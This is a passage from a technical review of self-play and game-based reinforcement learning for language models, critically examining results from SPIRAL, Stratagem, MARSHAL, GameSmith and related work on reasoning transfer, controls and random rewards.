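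Changing the annotator gives a partial check. With Llama 3.1 70B as the annotator and GPT-4o still as the benchmark's judge, the Llama model gained 8.4 points against GPT-4o instead of 13.6. The smaller gain could mean that the 70B model gave worse ratings, or that GPT-4o had been rewarding answers like its own. The result is harder to interpret because Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the teacher's answers in those runs. They also did not use a judge from another company or a panel of people, either of which would be a better test.

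### Measuring exploitability

A policy's *exploitability* is half its duality gap, which equals the amount by which the best rival's win rate against it exceeds one half under the judge that defined the game. It is zero at an equilibrium without a KL penalty. AlpacaEval can't measure exploitability because it compares a policy with one fixed opponent and usually uses a different judge. A policy could beat GPT-4 Turbo 90% of the time and still lose badly to another policy.

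To estimate exploitability, researchers would freeze the final policy, train a new model solely to beat it under the original judge, and measure the new model's win rate on prompts that neither had trained on. A win rate of 65% would show that exploitability is at least 0.15. A win rate near 50% would not rule out higher exploitability, since a better-trained rival might still win, so researchers would need to train several rivals from different starting points and with different methods. Each attempt could take as much compute as the original training.

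Another test, which takes less compute, is whether a rival can beat the policy by giving only the policy's better answers. This is impossible at an equilibrium without a penalty, where every answer the policy gives must tie with the policy as a whole. If a policy instead gives a strong answer half the time and a weak one half the time, and the strong answer beats the weak one 80% of the time, a rival that always gives the strong answer wins $\frac12(0.5)+\frac12(0.8)=0.65$ of its games. Researchers could build such a rival without training by sampling many answers from the policy and using the judge to pick the best.

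Tsai and colleagues' ratings suggest that this rival would have done well. At the start of the third round, there were still thousands of pairs of the model's own answers in which GPT-4o rated one answer at least 2 points above the other on its 6-point scale. Some of those gaps may be rating noise, and a rating is not a win rate. Tsai and colleagues did not test for equilibrium or evaluate the average of the policies from all rounds, to which the convergence theorem applies.

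Wu and colleagues came closer when they used PairRM to compare their models with one another. Each SPPO round beat the one before, but IPO's third-round model did better than SPPO's, so SPPO's final model had apparently not reached an equilibrium. Wu and colleagues attribute this result to PairRM's bias towards long answers, which IPO's model exploited. But PairRM's judgments define this game, including that bias, so the equilibrium policy may well give long answers. SPPO's better scores on other benchmarks could be partly due to stopping short of that equilibrium.

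## Experiments in games with fixed rules

IPO's model won by writing longer answers when PairRM was the judge, but a model can't do this when code decides the winner. To measure transfer, researchers train a model on small games of this kind, then test it on mathematics, science and general reasoning questions.

### Adversarial Taboo

Cheng and colleagues trained two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B. Each model first imitated games played by GPT-4, one for each of about 30,000 common English words. It then played against itself using a list of about 50,000 words. Each game lasted at most five turns and was a tie if nobody had won by then.

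The self-play was *offline*. The researchers froze a copy of the model, collected a full set of games from it, trained on those games, and only then collected more. They did this three times. Giving negative credit to losing moves made training unstable and damaged the model's general language ability, so they trained only on the winner's side. They also mixed in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions with answers from GPT-3, to keep the model from specializing in Taboo.

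The Alpaca data complicates the results. The scores here are geometric means over eight benchmarks.

| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Alpaca only, best of three epochs | 50.82 | 53.68 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then Alpaca | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| Imitation, then two rounds | 52.19 | 56.52 |
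| Imitation, then three rounds | 52.58 | 56.75 |

LLaMA gained 3.41 points in total, about one of which came from imitating GPT-4. The fairest baseline for the first self-play round is imitation followed by Alpaca training, because both runs include the Alpaca data. Compared with that baseline, self-play added 0.49 points for LLaMA and 0.29 for Baichuan. The next two rounds added another 0.89 and 0.66. More Alpaca training probably doesn't explain all of the later gains, since LLaMA's score with Alpaca alone peaked after two epochs, but Cheng and colleagues did not report a matching control for those rounds.

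Cheng and colleagues also tried two non-adversarial word games, Twenty Questions and Guess My City. After self-play on these games, LLaMA's mean scores were 47.79 and 48.78, lower than its score without any training. They credit Taboo's advantage to its adversarial rules. But the other two games had only 10,000 rounds of self-play each and covered only everyday objects and cities, while Taboo covered most of the English vocabulary. Taboo's greater variety of words could explain its advantage just as well as its adversarial rules.

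### One model in both seats

In SPIRAL's main experiments, Liu and colleagues had the current model play both sides in three games and updated it after every 128 samples, for 400 updates. They did not use the GPT-4 games or the offline batches. A run with a 4-billion-parameter model took about 25 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

The three games are Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, which they value differently. A trade can leave both players better off, but the scoring gives +1 to one player and −1 to the other, or zero to both, so the model earns a positive reward only when it does better than its partner.

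At each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then its move. Code checks the move but never scores the reasoning. When the game ends, training adjusts the probability of everything that each seat wrote, reasoning included, along the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{p}\sum_{t\in T_p}A_{G,p}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\,|\,s_t,p,G)\right].$$

Here $y_t$ is the response written in position $s_t$, $T_p$ is the set of turns that seat $p$ played in game $G$, and $A_{G,p}$ is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the seat did than expected. A positive advantage makes the seat's responses more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. All of a seat's turns in a game get the same advantage, so a blunder in a won game still becomes more probable.

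### A running baseline for each seat

Moving first is an advantage in Tic-Tac-Toe. If training used raw results, an ordinary first-seat win would count for as much as a surprising second-seat win. SPIRAL keeps a separate running average of results for each game and seat, and subtracts it:

$$b_{G,p}\leftarrow0.95\,b_{G,p}+0.05\,R_p,\qquad A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p}.$$

Suppose the first seat expects +0.4 and the second −0.4. The advantages are then:

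| Result | First seat | Second seat |
|---|---|---|
| First seat wins, as expected | $1-0.4=+0.6$ | $-1+0.4=-0.6$ |
| Second seat wins | $-1-0.4=-1.4$ | $1+0.4=+1.4$ |

An upset counts for more than twice as much as an expected win. If no games are drawn, the first seat wins 70% of the time, and its average advantage is $0.7\times0.6-0.3\times1.4=0$. The published algorithm updates the baseline with each result before the subtraction, which just multiplies all four numbers by 0.95. A single baseline for both seats would be useless because the two seats' results always cancel, which keeps their average near zero.

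In theory, a fixed baseline doesn't change the average update. It shifts the advantage of every possible response by the same amount, and because the probabilities of those responses sum to one, the effects of the shift cancel out on average. The baseline only reduces the noise from one batch to the next.

Removing the baselines had a much larger practical effect than that suggests. The model's responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until it wrote little more than the word "bet" in a box. Its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%, and its general reasoning score from 44% to 40%. Liu and colleagues place the collapse at 100, 150 or 200 steps in different parts of the paper. With the baselines, responses stayed around 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

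Liu and colleagues blame the noise, and the gradient did spike erratically before it fell to almost zero. The reward probably contributed too, because it credits reasoning only when the reasoning changes the result. Once a noisy update has shortened the reasoning, the reward may do little to lengthen it again.

### Scores on reasoning benchmarks

The table shows averages over eight benchmarks. Six are mathematics tests, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects. For the imitation runs, Liu and colleagues had the larger model Qwen3-32B play itself and trained the smaller models on 25,000 of its winning games.

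| Model | Before | Imitation | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Over three runs with different random seeds, the Qwen3-4B-Base average was 44.5 ± 0.5 for SPIRAL and 39.6 ± 0.4 for imitation, so chance alone doesn't explain these differences.

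However, only base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions, made large gains. At the start of training, Qwen3-4B-Base could hardly play. Its games lasted 1.69 moves on average, but Tic-Tac-Toe needs at least five to produce a winner, so most must have ended with an invalid move. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, it won 17.5% of Tic-Tac-Toe games and 21.5% of Kuhn Poker games, while a player that moved at random won 24.5% and 31.3%.

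Early training must therefore have taught the model much about giving a valid answer in the right format, which also helps on benchmarks. The Llama and DeepSeek models, which already had this skill, gained much less (2.0 and 1.4 points). Liu and colleagues report a gain of 1.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, but the eight scores they list give an average gain of only 1.0. Test conditions also differed slightly, since the base models saw worked examples before the GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro questions.

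The comparison with imitation is stronger evidence, because imitation also teaches format. Doubling the data to about 52,000 games left the imitation score at 39.7. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from reinforcement learning rather than the amount of data. That conclusion seems fair, but it doesn't show that the learning has to come from games. Reinforcement learning on about 12,000 mathematics problems raised the same base model to 46.0, slightly more than SPIRAL did.

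Adding games to the mathematics training seemed to help. Playing games first and then training on mathematics gave a score of 46.5, while the reverse order gave 48.1. The comparison lacks a control run that uses the extra computing time for more mathematics training.

### The choice of opponent

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn Poker against opponents that never changed. Random play caused training to collapse. The other results, averaged over the same benchmarks, were:

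| Opponent | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 34.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3 | 29.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 33.4 |
| The model itself | 43.4 |

This is the best evidence in the paper that self-play matters, since all three training runs used reinforcement learning on the same game. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of the opponent. The model that trained against Gemini won 0% of its games at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384, which they take as a sign that it had learned to exploit a static opponent. But a model that was learning to play well would also win more often, so the case for exploitation depends on the flat benchmark scores.

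The early losses suggest another cause. If a model loses every game, its baseline falls to −1 and its advantage is zero, so it learns nothing until it wins. Playing against a copy of itself avoids this problem, because one side gets a positive result in any game with a winner. In self-play, the model won between 50% and 52% of its games against a version from 16 steps earlier. The games were therefore close, but a model that had stopped learning would score about the same.

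*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with Qwen3-4B, a model that had already learned to reason at length. Training on Tic-Tac-Toe against a fixed expert made the model better at that game than self-play did, with a normalised score of 88.0 compared with 75.3 when moving first. But on Connect Four, which neither model had practised, the expert-trained model scored 20.4 and the self-play model scored 30.7.

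For Kuhn Poker, training against a fixed opponent worked worse than self-play even on the training game, and the resulting model scored exactly zero on every other game, presumably because it had stopped making valid moves in them. Self-play seems to protect against this failure on other games, at least for small games.

### What each game teaches

Liu and colleagues chose Tic-Tac-Toe to teach spatial reasoning, Kuhn Poker to teach probability and Simple Negotiation to teach optimisation. They trained a specialist model on each game, then had the specialists play one another at three new games. The Tic-Tac-Toe specialist won 56.0% of its games of Snake, which involves steering around a grid. The poker specialist won 91.7% of its games of Pig Dice, in which players decide when to stop rolling. The negotiation specialist won 55.8% of its games of Truth and Deception, in which one player tries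 to mislead the other.

These results fit the theory, but most of the differences disappear when the opponent is Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Model | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe specialist | 28.1% | 97.6% | 79.9% |
| Kuhn Poker specialist | 27.7% | 98.8% | 81.6% |
| Negotiation specialist | 26.4% | 98.6% | 82.8% |
| Trained on all three games | 31.6% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
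| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 25.2% | 97.6% | 75.5% |

An instruction-tuned model without SPIRAL training did almost as well at Pig Dice and Snake. Most of what the specialists learned was not specific to one game.

The benchmark averages also give only weak support to the idea that the games complement each other. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn Poker alone brought its average to 43.4, compared with 41.3 for Tic-Tac-Toe alone and 40.0 for negotiation alone. Combining Tic-Tac-Toe with Kuhn Poker gave 41.3, worse than poker alone. All three games together gave 44.5, and Kuhn Poker, a three-card game, produced nine-tenths of that gain over the base model by itself.

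Transfer to harder versions of the same games is clearer. In five-card Kuhn Poker, SPIRAL's model won 50.1% of its games, compared with 28.6% for the imitation model. In negotiations over eight resources, it won 31.0%, compared with 8.7%.

To explain how poker could help with mathematics, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for patterns of reasoning in 290 Kuhn Poker games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. It found three:

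| Pattern | Share of games | Share of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Working through cases one by one | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected values | 78% | 28% |
| Spotting regularities | 35% | 45% |

Liu and colleagues describe case analysis as transferring almost perfectly, because the percentages for the two domains nearly match. But a match doesn't show transfer. Mathematics solutions often divide a problem into cases, and a model trained only on mathematics might do so just as often. Liu and colleagues did not run the same analysis on such a model.

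The labelling method adds to the doubt. The analysis focused on winning poker games, which makes it hard to tell whether the same patterns are just as common in losses. One prompt to GPT-4.1 stated that patterns found in both domains "show transfer", and another asked for the clearest examples of transfer. People spot-checked the labels, but the paper reports no agreement rate.

Even the showcase example from Liu and colleagues is weak evidence. The problem involves rounding cosmic ages to the nearest power of ten, and they mark all of the late model's answers correct, including 20 minutes and 400,000 years, which are not powers of ten.

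### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the win

In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that win-or-lose rewards teach habits useful only inside the game. A model can win at poker by remembering that a king beats a queen, or by listing the cases and comparing their expected values. SPIRAL rewards both equally, although only the second helps with mathematics. They also object that a game's rules stay the same from turn to turn, whereas each step of a mathematical solution can change the problem.

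Their method keeps SPIRAL's games and baselines but changes the advantage to

$$A_{\text{mod}}=A_{\text{game}}\cdot\varphi+0.2\,\psi.$$

GPT-4 reads the game and gives it both new scores. The first, $\varphi$, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for reasoning that uses abstract concepts, clear structure and general principles. The second, $\psi$, runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the reasoning deepens, adapts to the opponent and stays coherent from turn to turn. These scores affect how much a win counts, but the winner is still determined by code. To save money, GPT-4 scores only a sample of the games, and the rest receive the batch average. Scoring costs about $100 per run.

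A worked example shows an odd feature of the formula. Take a win with an advantage of +0.6 and a loss with −0.6:

| Game | $\varphi$ | $\psi$ | Modified advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win with abstract, developing reasoning | 1 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Win by poker rules of thumb | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss with abstract, developing reasoning | 1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Loss by poker rules of thumb | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula penalises abstract reasoning that loses but does not penalise rules of thumb that lose, so $\varphi$ makes the model learn more from games with abstract reasoning, whether it wins or loses. It encourages abstraction only if abstract reasoning wins more often than expected. The term with $\psi$ directly rewards style, whatever the result.

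Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL's published code alongside their own method, Stratagem, on Qwen3-4B-Base. On the eight benchmarks that SPIRAL used, the base model averaged 33.1, SPIRAL 37.5 and Stratagem 43.3. Without $\psi$, Stratagem averaged 40.8, so both terms seem to help.

Liu and colleagues reported a score of 44.5 for SPIRAL from the same starting model, which is higher than Stratagem's. The two teams measured some benchmarks differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but Stratagem's advantage depends on a rerun of SPIRAL that scored seven points lower than the original.

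Some of the individual gains are also smaller than they sound. Stratagem scored twice as high as the base model and SPIRAL on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, but this was an increase from three correct answers to six. Liu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each of these problems, which gives a steadier estimate. The weight of 0.2 on $\psi$ did best on most of the reported benchmarks, while a weight of 0.3 gave a lower average of 38.9. If Feng and colleagues chose the weight by looking at these scores, the result for 0.2 is somewhat inflated.

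In Stratagem's human evaluation, five annotators who did not know which model had written each transcript rated Stratagem's reasoning 4.06 out of 5 for abstraction and SPIRAL's 3.24. The scores from GPT-4, the judge, agreed fairly well with those from Claude and Gemini models. So GPT-4 was measuring a quality that the annotators and other models could also identify, and training increased it. But the ratings came from game transcripts, so they can't show that more abstract talk about poker improves mathematical performance.

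### Adding a cooperative game

Yuan and colleagues trained models on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and Mini Hanabi, a small version of a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. In Mini Hanabi, both players earn a point for each card that either plays correctly, up to four points. The researchers wanted a model that plays well with other models, whether competing or cooperating.

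MARSHAL also assigns credit to each turn separately. For each turn, it adds up the rewards from that turn to the end of the game, then subtracts the average of these sums for the player's seat. Suppose a player's rewards over four turns of Hanabi are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The sums are 2, 2, 1 and 1. If the average for that seat is 1.5, the first two turns have an advantage of +0.5 and the last two −0.5. If every turn received the total reward instead, later moves would get credit for points scored before them.

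In Tic-Tac-Toe, turn-level credit can't separate good moves from bad, because the result comes only at the end and counts equally towards every turn. When Yuan and colleagues removed turn-level credit, their Tic-Tac-Toe specialist still did worse on most games. This may be because the smaller rewards for format and length do vary by turn.

Removing the separate averages for each seat also hurt performance, but without the collapse that Liu and colleagues saw. A Kuhn Poker specialist's score as first player in Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game, fell from 63.9 to 35.7, while its Tic-Tac-Toe score hardly changed. The effect was mild for the Hanabi specialist, which gets similar results in both seats anyway. SPIRAL's collapse may therefore depend on starting from a base model with a weak tendency to reason, though the two training procedures differ in other ways.

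Yuan and colleagues then tested their models on seven mathematics and question-answering benchmarks. They ran each model alone and in two multi-agent systems: MAD, where one side challenges the other's answer in a debate, and AutoGen, where agents work together on a solution.

| Training | Alone | Debate | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-4B) | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| SPIRAL | 63.75 | 73.41 | 80.05 |
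| Tic-Tac-Toe | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn Poker | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Mini Hanabi | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| All three games | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

Training on all three games gave the best result in both group settings, with gains of 3.5 and 3.0 points, but SPIRAL was better for a model working alone. The single-model scores are hard to trust. On AQUA, a set of algebra word problems, the untrained model scored 39.8 alone and 80.7 in debate. A gap that large may mean the single-model test had a problem with answer formats or length limits. AQUA also accounts for about 85% of the three-game model's net gain when it worked alone.

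Yuan and colleagues say that competitive games help in debate and cooperative games help in collaboration. The debate scores fit this, since both competitive specialists beat the Hanabi specialist. But in collaboration, the Kuhn Poker specialist scored the same as the Hanabi specialist, even though it trained on a purely competitive game. The largest gain, 10 points on AIME in the collaborative system, is three problems out of 30.

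The three-game model improved by 22.9% on a harder version of Hanabi, but it was playing with a copy of itself, so the gain may depend on a convention about hints that another partner wouldn't share.

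## Comparisons that separate the game from other causes of improvement

A model can get better at mathematics after game training without learning anything from winning and losing. It may have learned to put its answer where the grader looks for it, or copied the reasoning of a stronger model. Training may also have brought out skills that it already had. Researchers can test each explanation with a different control:

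| Possible cause of the gain | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the answer format | Teach the format without the games' reasoning | The control gains as much |
| Imitating a stronger teacher | Use the same teacher and amount of text, but no games | The control gains as much |
| Reinforcing existing skills | Give rewards at random | Scores rise anyway |
| Competition itself | Add self-play after the model has imitated a teacher | Scores rise further |

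### The same teacher with and without games

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Li and colleagues who analysed SPIN, ran several of these controls together in *GAMESMITH*. They added 26 games to SPIRAL's three. GPT-5 wrote the new games inside three templates, one for each SPIRAL game. In one of the poker games, the winner is the player whose cards add up closest to a target without exceeding it. The templates' code assigns the rewards and hides private information, so GPT-5 could not change those parts.

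A coding error could still reward the wrong player. Li and colleagues therefore had Qwen3-32B write a second version of each game from the same rules without seeing the first, and required both versions to give the same results for the same random moves. They also made 30 deliberately broken versions of SPIRAL's games, and their tests caught all of them. Only the comparison between two versions caught those in which the code swapped winner and loser.

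Qwen3-32B then played the games against itself, and smaller models trained on its reasoning and moves. For comparison, Qwen3-32B also produced the same amount of text from SPIRAL's three games alone, or from logic, spatial and mathematics problems. The format control kept GameSmith's prompts and final moves but deleted the reasoning. The table shows average scores on 13 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge, logic and keeping track of changing situations.

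| Training text | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | GLM-4-9B | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 53.5 | 54.3 | 43.1 |
| Format only | 28.8 | 13.3 | 17.7 | 8.4 |
| Non-game problems | 60.8 | 67.2 | 61.8 | 53.7 |
| SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 | 68.4 | 62.7 | 42.7 |
| GameSmith's games | 62.5 | 70.3 | 65.1 | 47.9 |

Training Qwen3-4B-Base on the non-game problems produced nine-tenths as much gain as training it on GameSmith's games, so most of that gain doesn't depend on games. Mistral-Nemo did much better with the non-game problems than with either set of games, and SPIRAL's games slightly lowered its score.

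The new games still have some advantage over the non-game problems on the other three models. It is largest in mathematics, where Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.7 after GameSmith's games and 40.6 after the non-game problems, even though 43% of those problems were competition mathematics. A different choice of problems might have closed the gap. Li and colleagues attribute the new games' advantage over SPIRAL's games to arithmetic, which many of the new games require for scoring hands and trades. If they are right, the model benefits from practice in calculation, which doesn't require an opponent.

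The variety of games matters more than the number of times the teacher plays them. With the amount of play held constant, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23. With all 29 families, the score rose from 57.0 to 62.3 over roughly the first 1,000 examples and then levelled off.

Nearly all of the format-control models' responses began with the answer, so training on bare moves had taught them to skip their reasoning. On Qwen3-8B-Base, 68.5% of the answers were in square brackets, like game moves. The control shows that the teacher's reasoning is essential, but it doesn't measure how much a base model would gain from learning to reason first and then put its answer in a box.

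### What self-play adds after imitation

Li and colleagues next trained the imitation models by self-play. SPIRAL's method judges each result against a running average for that game and seat. With hundreds of variants, each average rests on only a few games. GameSmith's new estimator, CRAB, also uses results from other games. The model plays each sampled variant five times per update. For each of those games, CRAB combines the average result of the other four, $\bar y$, with a prediction $m$ based on the seat, the rules and the size of the game:

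$$b=\frac{4\bar y+4m}{4+4}.$$

If the other four games averaged +0.5 and the prediction was +0.1, the baseline would be +0.3 and a win would count as +0.7. CRAB then subtracts half the estimated value of the current position, which gives more credit for winning from a bad position.

The table shows the change in the 13-benchmark average from self-play alone:

| Games and estimator | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | GLM-4-9B | Mistral-Nemo |
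|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL's games, SPIRAL's estimator | +1.9 | +0.4 | +1.1 | +0.2 |
| GameSmith's games, SPIRAL's estimator | +0.2 | +1.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| GameSmith's games, CRAB | +2.4 | +2.8 | +0.3 | +0.9 |

Self-play with CRAB helped all four models, but imitation had already raised their scores by 5 to 17 points. The smallest changes could easily be noise, since two CRAB runs with almost identical settings differed by up to 1.7 points at the same stage of training. Li and colleagues also report selected checkpoints for self-play but final weights for imitation, which favours self-play. The gain for Qwen3-4B-Base is more convincing than the others, because its score stayed above the starting point at every checkpoint they tested.

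Players can learn small games too well, which is one reason to add variety to self-play. On SPIRAL's games, the share of draws rose from 7% to 25% during Qwen3-4B-Base's training. With GameSmith's games and CRAB, it fell from 7% to 5%. Even so, self-play only slightly improved play on variants outside the training set. GameSmith's model won 42.5% of matches against an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, up from 39.7%.

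### Why self-play beat imitation in SPIRAL

In SPIRAL, self-play raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base almost twice as much as imitating Qwen3-32B did. GameSmith seems to show the reverse, with a large gain from imitation and a small one from self-play. Both results can hold because SPIRAL started self-play from the base model, while GameSmith started it from a model that had already learned from its teacher to reason at length and follow rules. Self-play could no longer produce a gain by teaching those habits. GameSmith does not report a run of self-play from the base model, so its results don't show which method would have been better from there.

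The choice of benchmarks also makes the disagreement look larger. On the five mathematics benchmarks that both teams used, imitating SPIRAL's games raised the average for Qwen3-4B-Base by 5.7 points in SPIRAL (from 37.6 to 43.3) and by a similar 7.1 points in GameSmith (from 32.5 to 39.6). GameSmith's larger overall gain from imitation came mainly from logic and tracking tests that Liu and colleagues did not use, where scores rose by 30.6 and 19.3 points. These large gains also left self-play less room to improve those scores.

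SPIRAL remains the better evidence that self-play can beat imitation from a base model, since self-play raised the five mathematics scores by 11.2 points. But it doesn't show that self-play is the better use of a fixed amount of computing. GameSmith's twelve main self-play runs took about 9,100 GPU-hours, or roughly 760 each. Its sixteen imitation runs took about 360 GPU-hours, or roughly 23 each, not counting the teacher's play. A fair test would give both methods the same starting model, computing budget and benchmarks.

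GameSmith ran SPIRAL's games only after imitation training, so it isn't a direct replication of SPIRAL. Feng and colleagues came closer by rerunning SPIRAL's code from the base model, but the gain they found was less than half the original.

### Learning from specialist search agents

GameSmith's teacher is a stronger language model, so students may copy its general style of reasoning along with its play. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) instead used teachers that cannot produce text, training a small neural network for each of four board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. Each network learned by playing itself and searching ahead, much as AlphaZero did.

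At each position, the search ran 50 simulations before it chose a move. A program turned the search's record into a short explanation of the chosen move, often with an alternative and a possible reply, and replayed the moves to check every statement. The language model then wrote its own answer to the position. A frozen copy of the same model, which was given the explanation as well as the position, scored each possible next token of that answer. Training moved the language model's probabilities towards the frozen copy's and used no stronger language model.

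As a control, Molfetta and colleagues replaced the search agents with a bot that follows fixed rules of thumb and does not search or learn. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Language model | Before | Taught by rule bot | Taught by search agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
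| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

The rule bot produced nearly four-fifths of the gain for Qwen3-4B-Base, so strong play by the teacher accounts for little of it. Self-play may matter more for playing unfamiliar games. Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate in those games rose from 15% to 35% with the rule bot and to 45% with the search agents. These percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests a test of about 20 games. The difference between the two teachers would then be only two games.

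The training procedure could also explain the mathematics scores. The frozen copy had thinking mode on and the student had it off, so the student may have learned to answer more like a model that thinks at length, whatever the subject. That would fit the results for Qwen3-8B, which improved by about 3 points with thinking off and hardly at all with thinking on.

### Three starting scores for one model

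Molfetta and colleagues measured a score of 56.4 for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, while Li and colleagues measured 63.2 and Liu and colleagues 73.4. They all tested the same model, so the 17-point gap must come from the prompts, the grading and other test conditions. After training with the search agents, the model scored 74.0 in Molfetta and colleagues' test, only 0.6 points above Liu and colleagues' score for the untrained model.

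Some of the improvement in these experiments may therefore be recovery from a poor test setup. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that putting questions in the official chat template sharply lowered the scores of older Qwen base models. Later gains from reinforcement learning mostly brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the level it had reached without the template.

This can't explain all the gains from games, because GameSmith's imitation model scored 79.4 on MATH-500 and SPIRAL's self-play model scored 78.2, both higher than any of the three starting scores. But it does make a gain over the untrained model weaker evidence than a difference between two trained models in the same test.

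### Random rewards

Reinforcement learning can also improve a model when the reward contains no information about which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the best-known example, in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

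One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that random rewards changed scores most on MATH-500 and Minerva Math and only marginally on LiveMathBench, where it found no sign of the same memorisation. Other researchers point to clipping, a limit on the size of each update that may favour answers to which the model already assigns high probability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how concentrated the model's probabilities are, and that concentrating them can bring out reasoning the model could already do.

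Memorised test questions can't fully explain the gains, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same responses with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of general pretraining and the other from shortly after training on more specialised text began. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7, so the effect depends on what the model has already learned.

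In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The best run overstates the typical effect, and identifying it requires the correct answers. Still, a model could improve without real problems or meaningful rewards, as long as the prompt told it to solve a mathematics problem.

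Game training could work similarly, since it also rewards long reasoning that ends in a boxed answer. Liu and colleagues reject this explanation for SPIRAL because training against a random opponent collapsed. But beating a random player still takes some skill, so the rewards in that run were not random. A more direct test would keep the self-play games but pick each winner at random. Neither SPIRAL nor GameSmith reports such a run.

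Two of SPIRAL's results count against the idea that self-play only helped Qwen models recall test questions. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 4.8 points on MATH-500, its smallest gain on the eight benchmarks, though its starting score was also highest there. Octothinker-8B-Base, a Llama derivative, also improved substantially. But it had already received extra training on mathematical text, and in Mao and colleagues' experiments, that kind of training made OLMo-2 responsive to random rewards.

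## Tests of negotiation and dialogue with human partners

Tests with people are the strictest way to check whether a model that learned to bargain with itself can bargain with anyone else, which a mathematics benchmark can't measure. Two copies of a model share the same weights, so one will usually interpret the other's odd wording or private conventions correctly. In a matching game, for example, both copies can settle on choosing left. A person doesn't share these habits. People also misread long messages, get annoyed, and turn down offers that a copy would accept.

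### Dividing books, hats and balls

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game that much of this evidence comes from. Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. The players discuss how to divide the items, and then each records the deal separately. If the records conflict, or the players never agree, both score zero.

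In one game between a person and a model, the values were:

| | Each of 3 books | Each of 3 hats | The ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Model** | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The person took the books for 6 points, and the model took the hats and the ball for 7. This deal is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other division would give one player more points without giving the other fewer. If they had swapped shares, the person would have scored 4 and the model 3. To find the better deal, the players have to learn something about each other's values. But the ball is worth points to both, so each has a reason to exaggerate its value.

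### Language drift and a frozen partner

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a small recurrent neural network to imitate them. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, using its score in simulated negotiations as the reward.

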